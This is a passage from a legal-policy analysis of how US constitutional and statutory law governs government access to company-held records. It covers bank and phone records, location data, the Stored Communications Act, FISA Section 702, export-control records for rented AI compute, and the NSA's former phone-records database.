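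Sending a suspect's name to thousands of institutions also creates a risk, because any recipient could leak a name or lose a list. In 2025 the requests went to 20,095 contacts. One organisation asked FinCEN for limits on how long institutions may keep the data, and for stronger encryption, access controls and audits.

A match tells the investigator which bank to approach. To get the account statements, the investigator still needs a subpoena or another legal order.

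## Does the US Constitution protect records that a company holds?

A detective's subpoena for the woman's account statements goes to her bank, not to her. Whether she can object on constitutional grounds depends on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. If obtaining her records is a "search," the police generally need a warrant. A magistrate may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what the police may look for. If obtaining the records is not a search, she has no Fourth Amendment objection, however weak the detective's reasons.

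Since 1967 the Supreme Court has mainly asked whether a person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In cases on company records, the justices have disagreed about how much of that expectation remains once someone else has the information.

### Cheques and phone numbers

Bankers, some of their customers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act as soon as the Treasury's rules appeared in 1972. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the rules 6–3. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a bank does not carry out a search when it copies a cheque and files the copy, because the government cannot see the copy until it obtains it through legal process. He also rejected the banks' complaint that they were doing the government's work, because a bank is itself a party to its customers' cheques.

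The Court also rejected the banks' objections to reporting large cash transactions. It did not decide whether customers could object to these reports, because none of the customers who sued had claimed to make such a transaction.

Lewis Powell, joined by Harry Blackmun, voted with the six-justice majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. He wrote that financial records can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that the government receives the reports without a judge's involvement. Without these two justices, the majority would have had only four votes. *Shultz* is therefore good authority for private retention of records and for reports above a high threshold, but much weaker authority for a central database of every payment.

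In dissent, Thurgood Marshall argued that the seizure took place when the bank made the copy. If the government forces an unwilling bank to photograph a customer's cheques, he said, it has seized them as surely as if it had sent someone to her home to photograph them.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia subpoenaed two banks where their suspect, Mitch Miller, had accounts. The banks handed over his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records. He had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. The Court ruled this way even though the Bank Secrecy Act required the banks to keep the records.

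William Brennan objected that nobody really volunteers information to a bank, because it is almost impossible to take part in economic life without an account. Congress later gave bank customers some protection by statute, but the constitutional rule stayed in place.

The Court applied the same reasoning to phone calls in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A man had robbed a woman in Baltimore and then started telephoning her. The police traced his car and, without a warrant, asked the phone company to record the numbers he dialled from home. He rang her that same day. The Court held by five votes to three that this was not a search, since he had conveyed the numbers to the company to make the call. Marshall dissented again, arguing that people do not meaningfully accept a risk when their only alternative is to do without a telephone.

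These two decisions created the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. For any record the doctrine covers, the customer's constitutional position is the same whether the company keeps the record and hands it over under subpoena or sends it to a central government database.

### Where a phone has been

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court exempted some records from the doctrine. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had ordered two phone companies, without a warrant, to hand over records of the masts a suspect's phone had connected to. One company turned over 127 days of data, and the order to the other covered seven days.

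The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days or more of location records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts declined to follow *Miller* and *Smith* because location records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques or dialled numbers do, and because a phone user doesn't "share" them in the normal sense, since the phone produces them whenever it is on. He was also concerned that the records covered everyone, so the police could go back and trace the movements of a person whom nobody had suspected at the time. Anthony Kennedy argued in dissent that the records belonged to the phone companies, just as Miller's had belonged to his banks. Samuel Alito, also dissenting, argued that an order to produce documents is not a search, and that treating it as one would endanger ordinary subpoenas.

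The US Supreme Court went further on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, apparently while talking on a mobile phone, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were near a place at a particular time. The warrant covered a circle of 150 metres around the credit union and went to Google, whose Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

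The warrant had three steps. Google first gave the police an hour of data, without names, on the 19 users inside the circle. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. Finally, the police asked Google to identify three of the nine, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that the police had conducted a search. Google's records were more precise than those in *Carpenter*, with about 720 readings a day compared with 101. They were also more the user's own, because people consulted and edited them as a kind of journal. Kagan compared them to emails, documents and photographs that happen to be stored on Google's servers.

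The government argued that two hours of movements reveal very little. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can reveal a great deal, and that the police had chosen the two hours in hindsight from a complete archive. The government also pointed out that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google account holders had turned it on. But Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, without telling them how often it would log their position or that the police might obtain the log. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires similar consent, so little would be protected if giving that consent meant losing protection.

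The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the court of appeals to decide whether each step of the search was supported by probable cause and described specifically enough. Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because the officers themselves chose whom to examine more closely. The officers had first asked for fuller data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. This is good evidence for one claimed advantage of company-held records, since Google imposed a limit that the warrant did not.

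Google had no legal duty to keep the data, though. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. A company with no duty to retain records can end the government's on-demand access to them by redesigning its product.

### The objections to *Chatrie*

Alito wrote the main dissent, which Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined in part. According to the Federalist Society's summary, he thought the Court should have dismissed the case because the good-faith rule would let the evidence in anyway, which would make the ruling advisory. Kagan answered that the court of appeals could still reconsider good faith in light of the new ruling.

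On the merits, Alito argued that this was not a search, because an order to produce documents is not one and because the third-party doctrine applied. He said the data covered a short period and a circle around a public place, and that Chatrie had given it to Google voluntarily. Kagan replied that *Carpenter* had already rejected the general arguments, and that the second batch of data showed users travelling to private homes, a school and a hospital.

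His warning about the ruling's consequences is harder to answer. As WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* recounts, he warned that if the police need a warrant "however brief the duration, however innocuous the request", they may soon need one for a customer's Amazon purchases or Venmo payments. A list of payments is close to what the Court left unprotected in *Miller*. WilmerHale considers *Miller* and *Smith* still good law, but expects their reach to keep shrinking. Barrett dissented on narrower grounds. She accepted *Carpenter*, but thought that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had chosen to disclose to Google.

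Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop both the privacy test and the third-party doctrine. He asked why location data that Chatrie gave to Google was not "truly shared" when a person's bank records are. The majority answered that location is more revealing and that phones are unavoidable. These are differences of degree, and many people would find it as hard to live without a bank account as without a phone. Gorsuch would instead ask whether the data was the user's property, which the Amendment protects as "effects". Google's terms described the data as the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. On this view, compelling a company to look through the data is also a search by the government.

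### The company's own rights

Companies can object to government inspection of their records in their own right, whatever rights their customers have. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and payment details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. A group of motel owners challenged the inspections, but not the duty to keep the records, and won 5–4 in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

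Sotomayor held that an owner must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. The protection is modest because an officer can issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and can guard the register if he fears that the owner will tamper with it before a ruling.

Antonin Scalia, in dissent, argued that hotels are a closely regulated industry, which inspectors may check without a warrant, and that surprise checks deter people from using cheap motels for crimes such as trafficking. The majority answered that the Court had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Alito, also dissenting, thought the ordinance had too many lawful uses for the Court to strike down the whole inspection rule.

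A cloud provider could use *Patel* to resist a rule that let officials read its customer records on the spot. But the right belongs to the provider, which can waive it. If a hotel voluntarily showed its register to the police, its guests would probably have no rights in the register under *Miller*.

### Compute records

Suppose a start-up in Ohio rents 2,000 chips from a cloud provider for six weeks to train a model on hospital data. The provider has the usual account and billing records. It also stores the start-up's code, the hospital data and the finished model, perhaps encrypted.

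The customer's name, address and payment details are the easiest case, because they closely resemble the records in *Miller*. Several appeals courts have also held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The government could probably obtain all of this with a subpoena, or require the provider to report it regularly.

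Billing and usage totals resemble the dialled numbers in *Smith*, since the provider records them for its own business. *Chatrie* probably doesn't change that, because a cloud invoice isn't a personal record like a diary, and renting 2,000 chips isn't an ordinary use of a phone. If that is right, the government could ask a provider to list every customer above some amount of computing, the equivalent of a geofence for large training runs, without the warrant that the police in Virginia needed.

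That conclusion is strongest for usage totals. A monthly total reveals little about the work, but a second-by-second log of chip, memory and network use might show what kind of model the start-up was training. As officials infer more from usage data, customers will have a better argument that it amounts to the contents of the job. But in both location cases the Court was worried about people's private lives, and a pattern of chip use mostly reveals a business plan.

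The contents of a workload are much more likely to be protected, because they resemble the documents and emails Kagan used as examples. If they are protected, the Constitution also limits the choice between company-held records and a central database. A provider could still hold the data and produce one customer's files under a warrant, but a central database of workloads would require the government to show probable cause against every customer at once, which it could hardly do.

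All of this is less certain because many of the customers are companies. The Fourth Amendment applies to companies, but in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Court said they cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. It allowed an agency to demand corporate records if the agency had the authority, the demand was not too vague and the information was reasonably relevant. Rehnquist relied on that decision in *Shultz*, and opponents of the Corporate Transparency Act have had to contend with the same line of cases. A start-up may therefore have a stronger claim under Gorsuch's property test, since he cites historical evidence that "effects" included commercial goods. So far he is the only justice to have adopted that test for cloud data.

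Foreign customers, the main concern of US export controls, have an even weaker claim. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, because he had no voluntary connection with the US. A company in Shanghai could argue that its data is stored in Ohio, but it is unclear how much that would help.

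### Can the government make a provider open an encrypted workload?

Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) that compelled access to encrypted workloads may be an unconstitutional search. This depends first on who is searching, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A company may look through its customers' files for its own reasons, but if it does so mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's agent.

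Federal law requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but not to look for them, and several appeals courts have held that platforms that scan voluntarily are not government agents. Lu applies this reasoning to a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud providers to report large foreign training runs they knew about that might help malicious hackers. She argues that this duty would not have made the providers government agents, because it did not require them to search. A duty to inspect training data probably would, because the big providers do not appear to inspect it for their own purposes.

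If software at the provider marks a training run as suspicious and no employee looks at it, an official who then opens the underlying data may be going further than the company did. In the child-abuse cases, two appeals courts have held that an official needs a warrant to do this, and two have held that no warrant is needed.

Lu must next show that customers reasonably expect privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys. They also offer confidential computing, which isolates data inside the hardware during processing so that the provider cannot read it. Lu compares this to a locked container. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it is like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu replies that nobody can guess or learn a good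 key, so encryption shuts people out as a lock does. *Chatrie*, which came after her article, makes this dispute less important, because the majority protected location data and described emails and documents as private without asking whether the user had encrypted them.

Contracts could weaken a customer's claim to constitutional protection. Some courts have held that users who accept terms allowing a company to inspect their files lose their expectation of privacy, while others have compared them to tenants, who keep their rights even though a landlord may enter. The main cloud providers' terms leave customers in control of their data and give no notice of monitoring for law enforcement. But a regulator could require providers to change those terms.

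The government's best reply is to concede that opening a workload is a search and argue that the search is reasonable. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court let federal agents inspect a licensed gun dealer's storeroom without a warrant because anyone who enters that business knows that inspections come with the licence. Officials could argue that companies that accept export-controlled chips also know to expect inspections. National security would be a strong reason for the inspections, and their purpose would be to check compliance with a regulation, not to gather evidence for a prosecution.

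This works fairly well for a data centre's own records, such as its chip inventory and customer list, if courts are willing to add a fifth industry to the four in *Patel*. It works badly for workloads, because the start-up in Ohio has only rented computing time, whereas the gun dealer held the licence and owned the storeroom. Courts have also accepted such inspections only when the rules limit the inspectors' discretion, and a power to open any customer's data would have few limits. The government would do better to get a warrant against a particular customer, which would remove most of Lu's Fourth Amendment objection.

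Even with a warrant, the government may get nothing readable from the provider. If the start-up holds the encryption keys, the government would need the provider to build a way in. Lu contends that ordering the provider to do so would violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. Lu's reasons are that courts have treated some computer code as expression and that a back door would contradict the companies' public promises about privacy. The question arose in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple write software to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before a court could settle it.

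This claim deserves less weight than the search argument. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and since 1994 Congress has required phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. Lu's argument about what providers must report is stronger. She expects courts to uphold a duty to report facts such as chip hours and dates, but to look harder at a duty to judge whether a customer's model could be dangerous, which is an opinion the provider may have no good way to form.

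The government could also demand the information from the developer instead of the provider, under the lenient test in *Morton Salt*. Nobody would have to break any encryption. A developer with something to hide may lie, but officials could at least compare its account of a training run with the provider's usage totals.

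## Which legal orders make a firm hand over stored records?

The Constitution allows the government to obtain most company-held records, so the limits on access come mainly from statutes. Officials can choose among several kinds of order, and the rules depend on the type of record and the type of firm, with banks and cloud providers, for example, falling under different laws.

### Congress's answer to *Miller*

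Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 two years after the Supreme Court held in *Miller* that a bank customer had no constitutional claim to his records. Under the act, a federal agency that wants a customer's records from a bank needs the customer's consent, a subpoena or summons, a search warrant or, if it has no subpoena power, a formal written request. To use a subpoena, the agency must have reason to believe the records are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry. It must also send the customer a copy and explain what the inquiry is about.

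Suppose a federal agent subpoenas the statements of the woman who deposited 12,000 dollars in cash. She has ten days to object in court if the agent serves her in person, or 14 if the papers are mailed. She must explain under oath why the records are irrelevant or how the agency broke the Act's procedures. She would probably lose, because relevance is easy to show, but she would know about the request. A judge can let the agency delay telling her for up to 90 days at a time if notice might lead her to flee or destroy evidence.

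The Act has wide gaps. It binds only federal agencies, so city police face no such limits unless their state has a similar law. It protects individuals and partnerships of up to five people, but not companies. It also exempts bank examiners and the reports that banks must file, so currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports reach FinCEN without notice to the customer. Congress therefore made access on demand slower and more visible but did not restrict the central database.

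The Act also exempts grand jury subpoenas. The agents in *Miller* used them, so Mitch Miller would have learned no more if the Act had been in force.

### From inspection to warrant

The check is weakest when a regulator inspects a firm it supervises. A bank examiner doesn't need to suspect any customer or get a judge's approval, and nobody tells the customers whose accounts are sampled. In some cases the firm can demand a review before it faces a penalty, as the motel owners did in *Patel*, but few banks want to fight their regulator.

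An agency official can issue an administrative subpoena if a statute gives the agency that power. The subpoena has to pass only the lenient *Morton Salt* test, which requires that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand be clear enough and the records be reasonably relevant. But the agency usually can't punish a firm for refusing until a court has ordered the firm to comply, so a firm that is willing to refuse is a real check on the agency.

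Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used these subpoenas to identify people behind social media accounts. It sent nearly 500 to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, according to *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. ICE withdrew some of its subpoenas after users sued or companies objected. The list is probably incomplete, because outsiders usually learn of a subpoena only when a user gets notice and goes to court, or when a company publishes it.

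The FBI issues most national security letters, though some other agencies can legally send certain kinds, such as demands to credit bureaus in terrorism investigations. A senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying, and no judge reviews the letter first. Letters to phone and internet companies cover subscriber and billing details, and other versions go to banks and credit bureaus. Since 2015 each letter has had to name a specific person, account or similar identifier. The FBI can bar the recipient from mentioning the letter by certifying that disclosure could cause harm, for example to national security or to the investigation. If the recipient asks for a review of this gag, the government must go to court within 30 days.

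A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious criminal charges. Prosecutors usually issue its subpoenas, often without the jurors having seen them. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court told judges to enforce such a subpoena against a relevance objection unless there is no reasonable possibility that the material will help the investigation. This standard is hardly higher than the one for an administrative subpoena, but prosecutors can use grand jury subpoenas only in criminal investigations, and the recipient can immediately ask a judge to cancel one.

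The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs government demands for data held by communications and cloud firms. Section 2703(d), in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, lets a judge order a provider to disclose customer records if the government offers "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Congress set this higher standard in 1994. The provider can ask the judge to cancel or narrow an order that covers an unusually large volume of records or would place an undue burden on it.

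A search warrant is the strongest order, because a judge must first find probable cause. The Stored Communications Act still allows officials to get some stored content without one, such as emails more than 180 days old. However, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant for emails, and prosecutors now generally get one. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* extended the warrant requirement to location records.

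| Order | Who issues it | What the issuer must show | Judge first? | Notice to the customer | Gag on the firm | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The regulator | That its rules cover the records | No | None | Depends on the industry | Review before a penalty, for some firms |
| Administrative subpoena | An agency official | Authority and reasonable relevance | No | Required for most individual bank customers, but not for cloud customers | By court order | Refuse, and the agency must go to court |
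| National security letter | Usually a senior FBI official | Relevance to a terrorism or spying investigation | No | None | By the issuing agency's certification | Ask a court to set aside the letter or the gag |
| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor, for the grand jury | Very little | No | Not required | By court order | Ask a judge to cancel it as unreasonable or oppressive |
| Section 2703(d) order | A judge | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation | Yes | Not required for records | By separate court order | Ask the judge to cancel or narrow it |
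| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Yes | Not required from a cloud provider's customer file | By separate court order | Mostly afterwards, when a defendant asks the court to exclude the evidence |
| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the intelligence director | That the target is a foreigner abroad who may have foreign intelligence | Only for the yearly procedures | None, unless prosecutors use the evidence | Yes | Petition the surveillance court |

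When no gag applies, the firm may warn its customer. The Securities and Exchange Commission tried and failed to stop Reddit from doing so in the first half of 2026, according to Cybernews' *Reddit defied US and German attempts to unmask users*.

Companies reject some requests. Microsoft received 27,412 law enforcement requests in the second half of 2025 and rejected 20 per cent outright. In more than 60 per cent it disclosed only non-content data, such as names, connection histories and billing information, and in 5 per cent it disclosed content, according to Cybernews' *Every law enforcement data request crosses his desk*. Reddit disclosed data in response to 906 of the 1,306 requests it received in the first half of 2026. These totals combine different kinds of order, and a rejection may mean only that an official filled in a form wrongly.

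Some refusals were clearly deliberate. *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company opposed four grand jury subpoenas about users who had criticised ICE, because it thought the First Amendment protected their posts. Reddit also caught 34 fraudulent requests from people posing as officials. A database that only officials can search would not be exposed to such requests.

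### Foreign intelligence orders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a secret court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Under Title I, the government must show the court probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The court hears only the government's side, and the target normally learns of the surveillance only if prosecutors intend to use the evidence.

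The court can also order some firms to produce business records when specific facts suggest that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent. A broader version of this power expired in 2020. The remaining version covers only common carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and a cloud provider isn't obviously any of these. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts 268,369 unique identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the business records collected in 2025, up from 63,260 in 2024.

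Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, doesn't require a court order for each target. The court approves the government's procedures for up to a year, and officials then send providers directives to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies keep what they collect and can search it later, including for Americans who had been in touch with a target, so the government builds up its own database from these demands.

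Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing orders and directives stay in force until their own expiry dates, as does the providers' protection from liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can therefore run until 17 March 2027, according to *The Restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

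Some lawmakers feared that providers would stop complying and go to court, but McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. Precedent supports that expectation, because when an earlier version of the law expired in 2008, the surveillance court held that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry.

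The House voted 235–191 in April to extend Section 702 until 2029, but the Senate voted 47–52 in June against taking up the bill. In late November supporters were still looking for a larger bill to attach it to, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The director of national intelligence had testified that month that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target after March. It might be unable to get one for a private Chinese company that merely rents chips, since the company may be neither a foreign power nor an agent of one.

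### One cloud customer

If federal prosecutors suspected that the Ohio start-up, which rented 2,000 chips for six weeks, was a front for a foreign buyer, the Stored Communications Act would let them subpoena its name, address, account number and network address, the length and type of service, session times, and the means and source of payment. To get other customer records, they would generally need a 2703(d) order, a warrant or the customer's consent.

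| Provider's record | Weakest order likely to reach it | Where there is doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, network address | Subpoena | Little |
| Card or bank account that pays the bill | Subpoena | Little |
| Start date, service type, session times | Subpoena | Whether a six-week rental is a "session" |
| Invoice amounts and daily chip use | 2703(d) order | Session times and service type may reveal most of it |
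| Passport copies and ownership papers | 2703(d) order | Whether a passport counts as part of the customer's "identity" |
| Second-by-second chip and network logs | 2703(d) order | Whether detailed logs amount to content |
| Code, hospital data, finished model | Warrant | The Act's text allows less if the customer gets notice |

The information in the third row could make the fourth almost unnecessary. If the provider's records list the service type as "cluster of 2,000 chips" and its session log shows 42 days of use, a prosecutor can work out that the start-up used up to 2,016,000 chip-hours (2,000 × 24 × 42) without seeing an invoice.

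The finished model probably counts as content even though the start-up never uploaded it. The Act covers material created by "computer processing" of what a customer sent to the provider, and that phrase describes training a model fairly well.

All of these orders cover only records the provider still has. Prosecutors can make it preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek an order, and can renew the request for another 90, but the Act doesn't require it to keep anything before they ask. When a grand jury subpoenaed the encrypted messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected.

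### Does a firm that only rents out chips count?

The Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over an electronic communications system. Congress wrote the second definition in 1986, when businesses sent data to outside firms for processing, and it fits a company that rents chips to the public over the internet.

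It fits other arrangements less well. A data centre built for a single AI developer may not be offering a service "to the public". A landlord who supplies the building, power and cooling for a tenant's own chips isn't processing anything. No court seems to have ruled on a firm that only rents out AI chips.

If the Act didn't apply, prosecutors could get a customer's invoices and logs with an ordinary subpoena, and the firm could volunteer them. A covered provider generally may not volunteer customer records to the government, except in cases such as an emergency or with the customer's consent. Under the U.S. Code, though, it may give them to anyone outside the government. Agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers (Mother Jones, *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026), so a provider's records could in principle reach an agency through a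 sale, without any order.

National security letters are narrower, because the version for communications firms refers only to communication services and doesn't mention remote computing. Section 702 is much wider. It names remote computing services and, since April 2024, has also covered many other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress added these providers after the surveillance court held that an unnamed company fell outside the old definition. In testimony for the Brennan Center, Goitein (2026) objected that the government could now compel "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. A company that rents out chips might therefore fall outside the law that protects its customers' records but still have to help with surveillance under Section 702, at least until the current directives expire.

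### Export-control records

Exporters have separate duties under the Commerce Department's export regulations (15 CFR part 762). Anyone involved in a covered export must keep the contracts, correspondence, financial records and other papers about it for five years. The five years run from the latest of the export, any later re-export or diversion that the firm knows of, and the end of the transaction. If the Bureau of Industry and Security or another agency asks for a record, even informally, the firm may not destroy it without that agency's written permission.

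BIS can inspect and copy these records without a judge's approval or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets it subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena if the recipient doesn't comply. Firms outside the US must produce their records too, although BIS would find it hard to enforce a subpoena in Malaysia. Its main leverage there is the power to refuse future licences.

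These powers work better for obtaining a chip seller's shipping file than a cloud provider's customer records. An agency can compel a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act to disclose those records only through the procedures the Act lists, and a routine inspection isn't one of them. BIS could get names, payment sources and session times with a subpoena, but it would usually need a 2703(d) order to get invoices. That order requires an ongoing criminal investigation, so an official who only wanted to check compliance could not get one. A court might decide that the newer export law overrides this limit, but that law's general wording on books and records doesn't mention the Stored Communications Act.

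BIS's new rule on data centres may avoid the problem because it expects the exporter to obtain and keep the data centre's know-your-customer checks. The provider may share customer records with a private company such as the exporter, and BIS can then inspect the copy in the exporter's files. BIS gets the checks from the time of the sale, but no record of how many chips each customer used afterwards.

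Consent could fill that gap, since the Act lets an agency obtain any customer record with the customer's agreement. Providers could rent controlled chips only to customers who agree to let BIS see their usage and billing records. If BIS required every provider to do this, customers would have no real alternative, and a court might doubt that they had consented.

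## What happened when US phone records moved from a government database back to the phone companies?

The FBI's power to demand business records for intelligence purposes was once broad enough to supply a central database of Americans' phone records, which the NSA ran from late 2001 until November 2015. Congress then made the agency leave the records with the phone companies and request what it needed, so the US has tried both government-held and company-held storage for the same kind of record.

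### The database

When someone completes a call, the phone company's equipment creates a call detail record, which shows who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said.

After the September 11 attacks, the NSA began collecting US phone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The fullest public account is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, and it lost its quorum in January 2025.

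About every 90 days, the court ordered certain companies to send the NSA a copy of each day's new call records and to tell almost nobody. Most of the calls were between two people inside the US. The records came without names or addresses, though the government could find those with a subpoena or a reverse directory. At the NSA's request, the companies removed the data showing which cell tower a phone had used.

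The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst could search them starting from one phone number, called a seed, once one of 22 designated officials had decided that the number met the test of reasonable, articulable suspicion. The analyst could then see every number that had been in contact with the seed, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of that second group. The Board calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, the three steps, or "hops", would reach 75, then 5,625, then more than 420,000 numbers.

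The suspicion test applied only to the seed. In 2012 the court let the NSA's software run all the approved seeds automatically and put the results in a separate "corporate store". Analysts could search that store using numbers that were not under suspicion, and the court's orders did not require a log of those searches. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds that year, and the Board estimated from this that the store would hold records involving more than 120 million numbers. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that suspects' networks of contacts never overlap, but even a fraction of it would include a great many people with no link to terrorism.

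The NSA also broke the court's rules for the main database. In early 2009 it told the court that it had been comparing incoming records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. The Board saw no sign of bad faith in this or other breaches, and blamed them on the programme's size and technical complexity.

The database was also incomplete. Officials told the *Washington Post* in February 2014 that the NSA was collecting less than 30 per cent of Americans' call records, partly because it had struggled to take in mobile data. An analyst who found no link between two numbers therefore could not rule one out.

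### What the reviewers concluded

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. President Obama appointed a Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, which reported that December. It concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks" (as quoted by the Cato Institute). It recommended that the government stop storing the records, leave them with the phone companies or a private third party, and be required to obtain a court order to access them.

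A month later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reached a harsher conclusion. It found, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the word "relevant" would set no limit if it covered every phone record in the country. The section also applied only to records that a company already had, and it allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them.

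The Board found no case involving a threat to the US in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the programme had been illegal but upheld his conviction.

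Otherwise the programme helped mainly by supplying more contacts of people investigators already knew, or by showing that a foreign plot had no American link. The extra contacts largely duplicated the FBI's own work. The Board accepted that ruling out false leads saves time in an emergency, but questioned whether that justified collecting everybody's call records.

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented from the legal finding and the advice to end the programme without a replacement. Brand argued that the programme's usefulness might not become clear until the country faced another large plot. Seven years without a success cannot disprove that, but the same argument would justify keeping almost any database.

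### How long the companies keep call records

Moving the records back raised the question of how long the companies would keep them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cited a federal rule, section 42.6 of the communications regulations, that required carriers to keep toll billing records for at least 18 months. The rule covers the caller's name, address and number, the number called, and the date, time and length of the call. The Federal Communications Commission extended the period from six months to 18 in 1986 at the Justice Department's request.

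Suppose investigators first suspected a man in March 2016 and wanted to know whom he had called. Under the old programme, the NSA could have looked back to March 2011. Under the 18-month rule, investigators could count on records of his toll calls only back to September 2014, and older records would be available only if the company had kept them. The rule also fits modern phone plans poorly, because a company that charges a flat monthly fee may not bill individual calls as toll calls.

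The Board nonetheless advised against requiring companies to keep records longer so that officials could search them, and Congress put no such requirement in the new law. Officials could therefore demand only the records that companies already held, and companies had to keep records only where the old billing rule applied.

### The replacement

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, with 67 votes in the Senate and 338 in the House. From the end of November 2015 the NSA could get call records only in this way:

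1. Analysts chose a specific selection term, usually a phone number. It had to identify one person, account or device, so the government could not ask for a whole area code.
2. The government applied to the surveillance court, showing reasonable, articulable suspicion that the term was associated with a foreign power engaged in terrorism or with its agent. A judge now made the decision that an NSA official used to make. In an emergency the attorney general could approve the request and apply to the court within seven days.
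3. Each company that received the order searched its own files and sent the NSA the calls to and from that number. An order could last up to 180 days, with new records arriving daily.
4. The NSA took the numbers in those records and sent them to the companies, which returned the calls of each of them. There was no third hop.
5. The NSA stored the results, and its analysts could search them alongside other intelligence.

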